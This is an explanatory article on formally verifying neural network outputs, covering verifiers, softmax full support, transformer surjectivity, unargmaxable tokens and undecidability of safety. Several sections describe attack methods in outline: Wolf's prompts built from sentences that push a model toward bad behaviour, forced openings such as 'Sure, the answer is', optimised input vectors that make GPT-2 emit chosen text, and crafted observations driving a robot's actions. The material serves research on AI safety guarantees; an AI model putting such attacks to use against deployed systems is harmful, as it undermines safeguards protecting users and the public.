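# Formal verification of neural network outputs: what can be proved impossible, and what type systems suggest

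## What it means to prove that a network cannot produce an output

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every run, including runs nobody has tried. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always finishes and gives the right answer. A neural network is also a program, although its details come from training rather than from a programmer, and researchers now try to prove things about networks too.

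Safety usually requires that a network never produce a certain kind of output, such as advice to hold course when another aircraft is dead ahead, or a stranger's email address. Some programming languages already have a similar guarantee in the form of a *type soundness* theorem: a program that passes the type checker never reaches certain listed errors. Whether a trained network can have a comparable guarantee depends first on what "never" covers.

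### Networks as fixed functions

A network takes in a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one number on each side. It doubles its input, adds 1, and replaces any negative result with 0:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x + 1)$$

The 2 and the 1 are the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data look right. The weights are then fixed, and in theory the same input always gives the same output. The step that turns negatives into 0 is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and many networks consist mostly of layers of weighted sums with ReLUs in between.

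We can tell from the formula alone that no input makes this $f$ produce −1. The input 2 makes it produce 5, so 5 is a *reachable output*. But if the only permitted inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, the output always lies between 1 and 3, so 5 becomes impossible even though the weights are unchanged. A claim of impossibility therefore has to specify the inputs it covers.

The standard verification question does this. Take a trained network $f$, a set $X$ of permitted inputs and a set $S$ of unsafe outputs, and ask whether

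$$f(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Together $X$ and $S$ make up the *specification*, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, or to find an input that breaks it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that, in practice, verifiers look for an $x$ in $X$ whose output is in $S$. Showing that no such $x$ exists proves that the network meets the specification.

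Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. Here $X$ contains every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and $S$ contains every output that would give the photograph a different label.

### Why samples are not enough

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour, because the inputs are continuous and any finite set of tests leaves infinitely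 many values unchecked.

A proof covers every input in $X$ at once. Tests check one $x$ at a time, so they can refute a safety claim but cannot establish it unless $X$ is small enough to try every input. For encounters with the other aircraft directly ahead, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never give the clear-of-conflict advisory anywhere in the region they specified. Their verifier also found an input that violated another property. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", one network was supposed to repeat that advisory or report clear of conflict, but on this input it did neither. Testing can find such violations too, and simulations had already revealed this one.

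A language model with a limit on prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, but usually still too many to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten pieces.

### Sound, complete, counterexample

A *counterexample* is a permitted input on which the network violates the specification. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the input 0.1 is a counterexample to the claim that $x + 1$ never exceeds 1 when $x \le 0.1$, because $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$.

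A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the answer is "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it declares true really is true. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, never returns "unknown". Neither quality is much use alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but proves nothing. If a program searches for a counterexample for a minute and declares the property proved when it finds none, it is complete, but it has only tested the network.

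An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how a method can be sound without being complete. A network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results, which gives $2x_1$, so the true output always lies between −2 and 2. A method that needs little computation tracks only the range of each intermediate number. The sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, so the method concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. This range is correct but too loose to rule out an output above 3, so the method has to return "unknown" when checking whether the output can exceed 3.

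If we split the range of $x_2$ at 0 and repeat the calculation on each half, each gives an output range from −3 to 3, which proves that the output never exceeds 3. Many complete verifiers keep splitting this way until they have settled every piece, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

The scoring of the field's annual contest reflects how much soundness matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Anyone can check a counterexample this way, but there is no equally easy way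 to check a verdict that no counterexample exists.

These proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues show that the network can behave differently when it runs on actual hardware, which rounds the results of its calculations.

### From scores to text

A language model adds chance to the picture. The network itself is still a fixed function. It takes a text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and returns one score for each token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token $k$ has score $z_k$, its probability of coming next is

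$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Software around the network then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

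The *decoding rule* is the procedure for picking the next token. Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, sets all other probabilities to zero, rescales the remaining ones and samples from them. The paper introduced this method because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have enough probability to derail a text under pure sampling.

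Suppose a network assigns four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Pure sampling picks the last token one time in twenty on average. Greedy decoding never picks it, and neither does top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.8, which keeps only the two most likely tokens. The network and prompt are the same in all three cases, so whether the last token can appear depends only on the decoding rule.

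Softmax never yields exactly zero, so every string of tokens has a nonzero probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. At least in exact arithmetic, pure sampling can therefore produce any string within the length limit from any prompt, so no proof can rule out a forbidden sentence, however well the network was trained. Changing the temperature, a constant that divides all the scores before the softmax, makes the distribution sharper or flatter but leaves every probability above zero.

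Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can never output a token that isn't the most probable for at least one input. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for such tokens and found some in 13. The tokens were rare, and their absence is unlikely to affect quality. They are impossible to output only under greedy decoding, and can be produced if the model uses sampling instead.

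A theorem about a language model's text therefore has to state the decoding rule along with the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the rule, but users of a hosted model may not be able to. For example, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Four kinds of unsafe output

The verification question also needs a definition of $S$, and some properties are much harder to define than others. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks for these tasks. But one can often define a particular thing that the network should not do.

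The easiest case is a numerical range, such as a requirement that a robot's speed must stay under a limit or that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of five. A few inequalities fully define $S$, and most work on network verification concerns properties of this kind.

A list of forbidden strings also defines a violation exactly. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) count a response as a privacy leak if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a failed energy company. A program can check a text against such a list in a single pass. But the definition excludes addresses with "at" spelled out in place of the symbol, even though a reader would learn just as much from them.

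The set of programs that delete a file when run is precisely defined, but there is no general way to check whether a program belongs to it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether it will ever perform a given harmful action. If every program halts within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, running it gives the answer. Working tools mostly examine the text instead. To detect insecure code, Wadhwa and colleagues use pattern-matching rules from an existing benchmark, but a program can be insecure without matching any of them.

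"Harmful advice" has no complete formal specification, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers usually substitute an *oracle*, a fixed, computable test that labels a finished response as acceptable or not. For toxicity, their oracle is a trained classifier with a cut-off score of 0.5. Any guarantee then applies only to the classifier's scores. If the classifier misses a veiled threat, that threat will count as safe even in a flawless proof.

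### Impossible, improbable, blocked

People who say an output is ruled out may mean any of three things, and notation from Amer and colleagues helps to distinguish them. They treat a language model's random draws as a second input, a seed $r$, so that the prompt $u$ and the seed $r$ together determine the response $G(u, r)$. The sampled model is then a deterministic function of $u$ and $r$, and the verification question applies to it unchanged.

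An unsafe output is impossible if $G(u, r)$ lies outside $S$ for every permitted prompt and every seed.

An output in $S$ is improbable for a given prompt if few seeds lead to $S$. That can be a valuable property, but if one response in a million is unsafe, a service that produces ten million responses a day should expect about ten unsafe ones daily. Adversaries can also make unsafe outputs more likely, since they choose the prompt. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf (2023) proves within a theoretical framework that if a model shows a behaviour with any nonzero probability, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that grows with the length of the prompt. In that setting, training that makes a behaviour less likely without removing it does not protect against someone who searches for those prompts.

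An output is blocked if the network can generate it but another part of the system stops it from being released. Amer and colleagues model this part as a separate function, a guard, that reads each response and passes or withholds it. A guard can be perfectly reliable for a specification as simple as a list of banned phrases. Constrained decoding also blocks outputs. Before each token is chosen, it removes any candidate that would break a formal rule. The guarantee then applies to the whole system and not to the weights, so, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, an adversary can remove the filter from a model with public weights.

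An *unconstrained network* is a trained network with no added rule that forces its outputs to satisfy the specification. Proving an output impossible "without formal output constraints" means proving that such a network cannot produce it. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling do not count as such a rule, because they select tokens by probability, without reference to $S$.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* whether anyone can ever guarantee that a trained model will not generate harmful content. They call a network *surjective* if every possible output is reachable. If a network is surjective, no output can be proved impossible unless $X$ excludes some inputs. Even when an output is reachable, though, finding an input that produces it may take more computation than is feasible for an attacker.

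## Theorems on which outputs a network can produce at all

### Pure sampling rules nothing out

Suppose a language model gives three possible next tokens the scores 4, 1 and −6. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.00004. A million independent draws from this distribution produce the third token about 43 times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 never pick it.

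Statisticians say that a softmax model has *full support*, meaning that every string has a positive probability after every prompt.

We can even calculate a minimum for that probability. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $R$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then every token has a probability of at least $e^{-R}/V$ at every step. A string of $n$ tokens therefore has a probability of at least

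$$\left(\frac{e^{-R}}{V}\right)^{n}.$$

With $R = 20$, $V = 50{,}000$ and $n = 10$, the minimum is about $10^{-134}$. A string with that probability is possible, but nobody will ever see it. We therefore learn very little about risk from knowing that a model has full support. A forbidden string might have a probability of one half or of $10^{-134}$, and we can find out which only by calculating or measuring it on the particular model.

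Rounding creates an exception. In the common 32-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. The same weights can give that token a positive probability in a more precise format.

### Why normalised layers can reach every vector

When a network's output isn't drawn at random, some outputs may be impossible. Jiang and Haghtalab study networks as fixed functions from vectors (lists of numbers) to vectors, and ask which of them are surjective, meaning that every output vector is produced by some input. A network whose weights are all zero is not, since it returns the same output for every input. Knowing that some choice of weights makes a network surjective would not help much, because training might never find those weights.

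They therefore call a type of network *almost always surjective* if, for all weights outside a set of zero volume, the network can produce all outputs outside a set of zero volume. For a square, volume means area, so a line drawn on it has zero volume, and a randomly thrown dart will almost surely miss the line. Jiang and Haghtalab argue informally, but have not proved, that training involves enough randomness for the final weights to resemble such a throw. A designer can also deliberately aim for the exceptional set, for example with an output layer that excludes certain values.

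Their main theorem doesn't depend on this argument, because it holds for every choice of weights. It concerns the *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Most modern transformers wrap each layer in a *pre-layer normalisation*:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The layer maps a vector $x$ to $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $f$ is the layer's trained computation and LN is layer normalisation. LN subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by trained constants. Normalised vectors have a limited length however long $x$ is, and $f$ is continuous, so the length of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which is how far the layer moves $x$, never exceeds some constant $M$.

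A one-dimensional example shows why such a function reaches every value. The function $g(x) = x + 3\sin x$ moves every number by at most 3, so $g(7)$ is at most 10 and $g(13)$ is at least 10. Since $g$ is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere between 7 and 13, and it does at about $x = 7.36$. The same reasoning works for any target and any continuous function that moves numbers by a limited amount.

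For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: if a continuous function sends every point of a solid ball to a point in the same ball, at least one point stays where it is. Pick any target vector $y$ and define

$$F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\| + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\|y\| + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some point $x^*$ satisfies $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$. Moving the last term to the other side gives $g(x^*) = y$, so the layer can output $y$.

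The proof uses only the continuity of $f$, so every output vector remains reachable however safety training changes $f$. The proof also covers sequences of vectors and other normalisation methods with bounded outputs. Because a composition of surjective functions is surjective, the result extends from one layer to a stack of layers.

### Layers without this guarantee

The guarantee can fail for the same computations without the wrapper. Consider two layers of weights with a ReLU in between, and suppose that all the weights leading to the first output are positive. ReLU never returns a negative number, so the first output can't fall below the constant that the last layer adds. For example,

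$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x) + 1$$

never drops below 1. Weights with this sign pattern fill a region of positive volume, so these networks are not almost always surjective. A similar argument works for GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose lowest value is about −0.17.

But that region can be tiny. If 1,000 weights lead to an output and their signs are random, the chance that all are positive is $2^{-1000}$. The theorem shows that some networks of this kind cannot produce some outputs, but not that trained networks usually have this limitation.

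Jiang and Haghtalab also prove a negative result for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. It computes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights from a softmax. For some settings, lengthening the vector at the second position reduces its weight so much that its contribution to the average stays bounded. With these settings, attention cannot produce a small first output together with a very long second one.

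*Linear attention*, which drops the softmax, is almost always surjective in the version studied. With the earlier positions fixed, each output depends on its input roughly as $mx + nx^3$ does in one dimension. Such a cubic runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it takes every value.

### Images and robots

The theorem for normalised layers has a direct application to image generators. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and changes it in small steps:

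$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h_k\, v(x_k, t_k),$$

where $v$ is a trained network, $t_k$ is the time and $h_k$ is the size of the step. Some versions add fresh noise at each step, but the deterministic ones do not. Because $v$ normalises its input, each step adds a bounded change to the current image, just as $g$ does. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that for any image at all, some starting noise leads to it.

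An attacker who can choose the noise could therefore, in principle, obtain any picture from such a model. If a service draws the noise itself, users can't choose it, so the risk depends on how probable the dangerous starting points are. The theorem doesn't establish that probability.

Jiang and Haghtalab's robot example is a published controller for a walking humanoid. At each step, a transformer takes the past observations and actions, plus the newest observation, and returns the next action. With the history fixed, the next action depends only on the newest observation, which passes through a stack of normalised layers, so for any desired action there is an observation vector that produces it. The same argument applies at every step, so suitable observations can produce almost any sequence of actions, including dangerous ones.

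They suggest that an attacker might play the robot a video clip. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable list of numbers exists, and the robot's cameras and joint sensors may not be able to produce it. If the set $X$ of permitted inputs contains only physically possible observations, a dangerous movement may still be impossible. Proving that would require an exact description of the readings the sensors can produce.

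Even so, Jiang and Haghtalab consider surjectivity more worrying for robots than for text. An attacker looking for an input that produces a given output has to know that output already. Someone who can write out a dangerous recipe in full gains little by making a model repeat it. But an attacker may well know which path would make a drone hit a person, and making the drone fly that path does the harm.

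### From free vectors to typed prompts

A language model receives text as vectors too. A table assigns each token a fixed vector, its *embedding*, and the transformer works on the sequence of embeddings. The surjectivity theorem assumes that the attacker can replace these embeddings with any vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab concede that it therefore doesn't apply directly to typed prompts. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a user of an ordinary chat service can choose among only 50,000 vectors for each position, while someone who has downloaded the weights can feed in any vector.

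They tested the free-vector case on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. They searched for input vectors that would produce each target, using gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error. The search succeeded for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token.

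In this test the attacker could use the search to choose one input vector for every output token, so the attacker supplied all the content. The result matters most for copyright disputes, because if freely chosen vectors can make a model output an article that was not in its training data, then extracting a text with contrived inputs is weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

When a language model writes, it reads its own earlier output, and the attacker controls only the prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of this process. The network turns a prompt of $n$ vectors into an output $b_1$, takes $b_1$ as its next input, and produces $b_2$. Each normalised layer moves a vector by a limited amount, so the whole stack moves it by at most some distance $C$, which depends on the weights but not on the prompt. Since $b_2$ is the result of moving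 $b_1$ in this way,

$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C.$$

Whatever the weights, no prompt can produce two successive outputs that are more than $C$ apart. The limited movement helped the attacker produce any single output, because the attacker could start close enough to it. Here it hinders the attacker, because the network sets the starting point for the second output.

This limitation provides little reassurance about text, although Jiang and Haghtalab call it "arguably reassuring". A real language model converts $b_1$ into a token and takes that token's embedding as input, not $b_1$ itself. Many different vectors lead to the same token, so two words may be easy to produce even if a particular pair of successive vectors corresponding to them is unreachable.

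The same caution applies to a result about *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) starts from a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. The paper concludes that almost surely no typed prompt can produce a steered state, though a typed prompt might still lead to the same text through a different state.

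### Most long responses are unreachable

For typed prompts and greedy decoding, we can prove that some outputs are impossible just by counting. Greedy decoding turns each prompt into exactly one response. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of prompts with at most $n$ tokens is

$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^n < \frac{V^{n+1}}{V-1}.$$

But there are $V^m$ strings of $m$ tokens. If $m$ is greater than the maximum prompt length $n$, there are fewer prompts than strings, so greedy decoding cannot produce every string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, it can produce fewer than one in 49,999 of the strings with 1,001 tokens, and at most about one in $10^{47}$ of those with 1,010 tokens.

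*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for sampling. Because probabilities add up to 1, a prompt can give at most 100 responses a probability of 1% or more. When prompts are much shorter than responses, there are again too few prompts to cover every response, so some responses stay below 1% for every prompt. The same holds for any other threshold, provided the responses are long enough.

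Even free vectors run into a limit of this kind, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume that all entries of a vector lie between $-r$ and $r$ and that the network cannot tell apart values closer than about $\varepsilon$. An input of $m$ free vectors with $d$ entries each then allows at most

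$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different responses. Some strings must be unreachable once their length $n$ exceeds

$$m \cdot \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}.$$

If $d$ is 1,000, $2r/\varepsilon$ is 65,536 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, then each free vector can account for at most about 1,025 tokens of output, and each typed token for at most about one. Beyond the limit, each additional output token divides the reachable share of outputs by 50,000.

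Meyer and colleagues checked this on models from four families: Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They optimised between one and five free vectors to make a model output a given text, and tried 20 texts for each combination of length and number of vectors. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. In their results for one Qwen model, this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. For natural text, the theoretical limit was about 8 to 20 times the measured one, depending on the model. Some of that gap may come from the search, since failing to find suitable vectors doesn't prove that none exist.

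They also prove that if no prompt makes greedy decoding produce a string, sampling never produces that string with a probability above 50%. If the string's probability were higher, each of its tokens would have a probability above 50% at its own step. Each would then be the most likely token, so greedy decoding would produce the string.

These arguments show that vast numbers of responses are unreachable, but they don't identify any. Almost all strings of 1,001 random tokens are gibberish that nobody would want to forbid. The sentences we want to forbid are usually short, and a prompt that quotes such a sentence and asks the model to repeat it needs only a few extra tokens, so counting can't exclude the sentence. To prove it impossible, we would have to show that every response containing it is unreachable, and that depends on the model's particular weights.

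### Tokens that greedy decoding can never choose

The final layer of a language model can make specific tokens impossible under greedy decoding, and in this case we can find out which. The model has an output vector $w_k$ for each token. To score the token, it multiplies the entries of $w_k$ by those of the network's final vector $h$ and adds up the products:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h.$$

The vector $h$ might have 1,000 entries, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores can't vary independently. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) notes that this *softmax bottleneck* restricts which probability distributions a model can produce.

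Take a vocabulary of four tokens with output vectors in the plane:

$$A = (3, 0), \quad B = (0, 3), \quad C = (-3, -3), \quad D = (1, 0.5).$$

The point $D$ lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and equals $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac13 B + \tfrac16 C$. Whatever $h$ is, the score of $D$ is therefore the same weighted average of the other three scores, so it can't exceed all three. Even if $h$ points directly towards $D$, as $(2, 1)$ does, $A$ gets a score of 6 and $D$ only 2.5. Greedy decoding never has to choose $D$, though it could at $h = (0,0)$, where all four tokens tie. If we move $D$ out to $(3, 3)$, it easily gets the highest score at $h = (1, 1)$.

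Sampling can still produce $D$. At $h = (0, 0)$, each of the four tokens has a probability of 25%. With the weights above, the probability of $D$ never exceeds one third. At $h = (1, 0)$, $D$ has the second-highest score, so a rule that samples from the two most likely tokens can also select it.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general theorem for language models in *Stolen Probability*. If a token's output vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's output vectors, then for every $h$ some other token is at least as likely. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all; in the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

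This theorem requires scores without a *bias*, a constant that some models add to each token's score. In the example, a bias of 1 for $D$ alone would make it the top choice at $h = (0, 0)$. Demeter and colleagues found that the biases in one of their models were small on average and treated them as unimportant. Grivas and colleagues later developed an exact test that takes biases into account. For a token $t$ with bias $b_t$, they look for an $h$ that satisfies

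$$(w_i - w_t)\cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i.$$

Each inequality restricts $h$ to one side of a boundary. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, either finds an $h$ that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists. Grivas and colleagues limited the entries of $h$ to between −100 and 100, on the grounds that real networks don't produce arbitrarily large values.

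The number of such tokens depends heavily on how many entries the vectors have. Demeter and colleagues trained small language models of two types and used an approximate test to detect words inside the hull. For one type, the test flagged 6,155 words with 50 entries per vector and 2,064 with 200. These counts partly reflect the method, because the researchers set the test's threshold so that it would flag at least 1,000 words.

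In the exact tests by Grivas and colleagues, the 13 models with impossible tokens were all translation models from a single collection of 32. The seven language models they tested, including GPT-2, had none. Most of the impossible tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no impossible tokens.

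Geometry helps to explain this, because with more dimensions a point has more directions in which it can stick out from the rest. In a randomly generated output layer for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected no impossible tokens once the vectors had more than about 30 entries. The translation models they tested used vectors with at least 256 entries. These models are small by current standards, so the measurements don't directly settle the question for today's largest ones.

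A developer could deliberately place an unwanted token's vector inside the hull. In a model without biases, greedy decoding could then never select that token except in a tie, even if an attacker could feed in arbitrary input vectors. But the model could still express the same meaning by spelling the word with shorter tokens or using a synonym.

### Prompts that make bad behaviour likely

Most of the results so far concern exact outputs, but safety more often concerns a type of behaviour, such as racist replies, which many different strings can express. Wolf's theorem is about this kind of behaviour in response to ordinary text prompts.

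The theorem assumes that every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good). It also treats the language model's probability distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad component may be extremely small, but not zero. There are two further assumptions:

- The bad component stays bad: after any prompt, the average score of its next sentence is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
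- The components remain distinguishable: in text written by $P_-$, each new sentence is, on average, more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by a factor of more than $e^{\beta}$. (The average is over the logarithm of the factor.)

Under these assumptions, Wolf proves that for any $\epsilon > 0$ some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. A prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

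sentences is enough.

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that $P_-$ would generate. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the text comes from the bad component by about $e^{\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is about two in a billion, so that $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, and $\beta = 5$, the odds are about even after four sentences and about 150 to 1 in favour of the bad component after five. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences.

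Common protections lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to that instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good component, and the attacker has to outweigh them. If the system generates $n$ responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs a further $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. With $\beta = 5$ and 1,000 responses, that is again about 1.4 sentences.

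Wolf tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a substitute for $P_-$. Prompts made of sentences from this copy pushed the original towards the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences. A default instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The estimate of $\beta$ was five times lower for the version of the model without safety training. Wolf therefore conjectures that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, because it separates the good and bad components more sharply.

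This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a model that ignores its prompt and gives a harmful reply once in a billion times. No prompt can make this model's harmful replies more likely, and it has no component that stays harmful from one sentence to the next, which the theorem requires. Full support doesn't guarantee such a component, because softmax makes every harmful sentence possible but doesn't ensure that one harmful sentence makes the next more likely. Real language models tend to continue in the style of their prompt, which makes the assumptions plausible for them. Whether a particular safety-trained model satisfies them exactly is an empirical question, and the Llama experiment offers only indirect evidence because it used a substitute component.

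Yu and colleagues proved that, for any transformer, adding a prompt barely changes a response's average log-probability per token if the response is long enough compared with the prompt. The prompt's influence fades as the response grows because the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the network reads. A long text that is improbable at almost every step will therefore remain improbable when a short prompt is added.

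This is compatible with Wolf's result, and many attacks don't need the prompt to have a lasting influence. Jiang and Haghtalab describe attacks that only force the model to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is". After that opening, a harmful continuation can be likely even if the prompt has no further influence.

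## Theorems on when safety can be decided and at what cost

No general method can prove that an ordinary program never produces an unsafe output from a permitted input, even when this is true. Such methods exist for trained networks, but in the worst case they take far too long to be usable.

### No procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe

In 1936, Alan Turing proved a theorem whose modern form is that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a procedure $H$ could do this, we could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own text and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. If $H$ returns "stops", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ returns "runs forever", $D$ stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so $H$ can't exist.

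The same limit applies to safety, as Kang and Kim (2026) show in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. Suppose a procedure could separate the programs that never delete a file from those that do. Take any program $Q$ that deletes a file. For an arbitrary program $E$, build a new program $P_E$ with two steps:

1. Simulate $E$ without touching any real files.
2. If the simulation finishes, run $Q$.

$P_E$ deletes a file exactly when $E$ stops. No procedure can classify every $P_E$ as safe or unsafe, because it would also determine which programs stop, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any violation a program can commit, as long as simulating another program first neither commits nor prevents it.

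*Rice's theorem* (1953) is the best-known general result of this kind. It concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program returns for each input. If some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether its function has that property. "Never returns a banned word" is such a property. The function doesn't include actions the program takes while running, such as deleting a file, so Kang and Kim use the reduction directly instead of citing Rice. Neither result covers properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command, which a simple search can settle.

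These theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that accepts only safe programs and rejects some safe ones, as type checkers do.

### Networks are finite, but agents may not be

A trained network is a very restricted program. As Albarghouthi explains, most networks have no loops, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, loops once per item. A network therefore always stops. If it also uses finite precision and its inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible inputs, and running it on all of them would settle any checkable property of its outputs.

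Kang and Kim make the same point about computers in general. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. Checking every reachable state would count as a proof, because the list of states is known to be complete, but nobody can do this for a realistic system.

A language model that can write and reread text without limit is different, because the text serves as memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with unlimited *chain of thought* (text that a model writes before its answer) can compute anything a computer program can. The proof simulates a counter machine, a primitive computer that stores a few whole numbers, changes them by fixed amounts and tests whether they are zero. Attention can count earlier tokens, so the written text can record the counters.

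This proof requires far more resources than a deployed chatbot has. The text must be able to grow without limit. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that the construction also needs numerical precision that grows with the running time, and that it takes exponentially longer than the computation it simulates. An agent with tools can get unbounded memory more simply, by saving notes to files and running programs.

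A model with limits on prompt and response length can write only finitely many programs, so a table exists that correctly labels each one as safe or unsafe to run. But no general method can fill in such tables for every length limit, because that would require determining what arbitrary programs do when they run. Proving that a network never outputs the text of a particular program is still a finite problem.

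### One example refutes safety, but no number of tests proves it

Kang and Kim describe safety in terms of a relation $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$, which is true if program $P$ commits a violation within $s$ steps on input $x$. Anyone can check a single case by running the program for $s$ steps. The program is safe if

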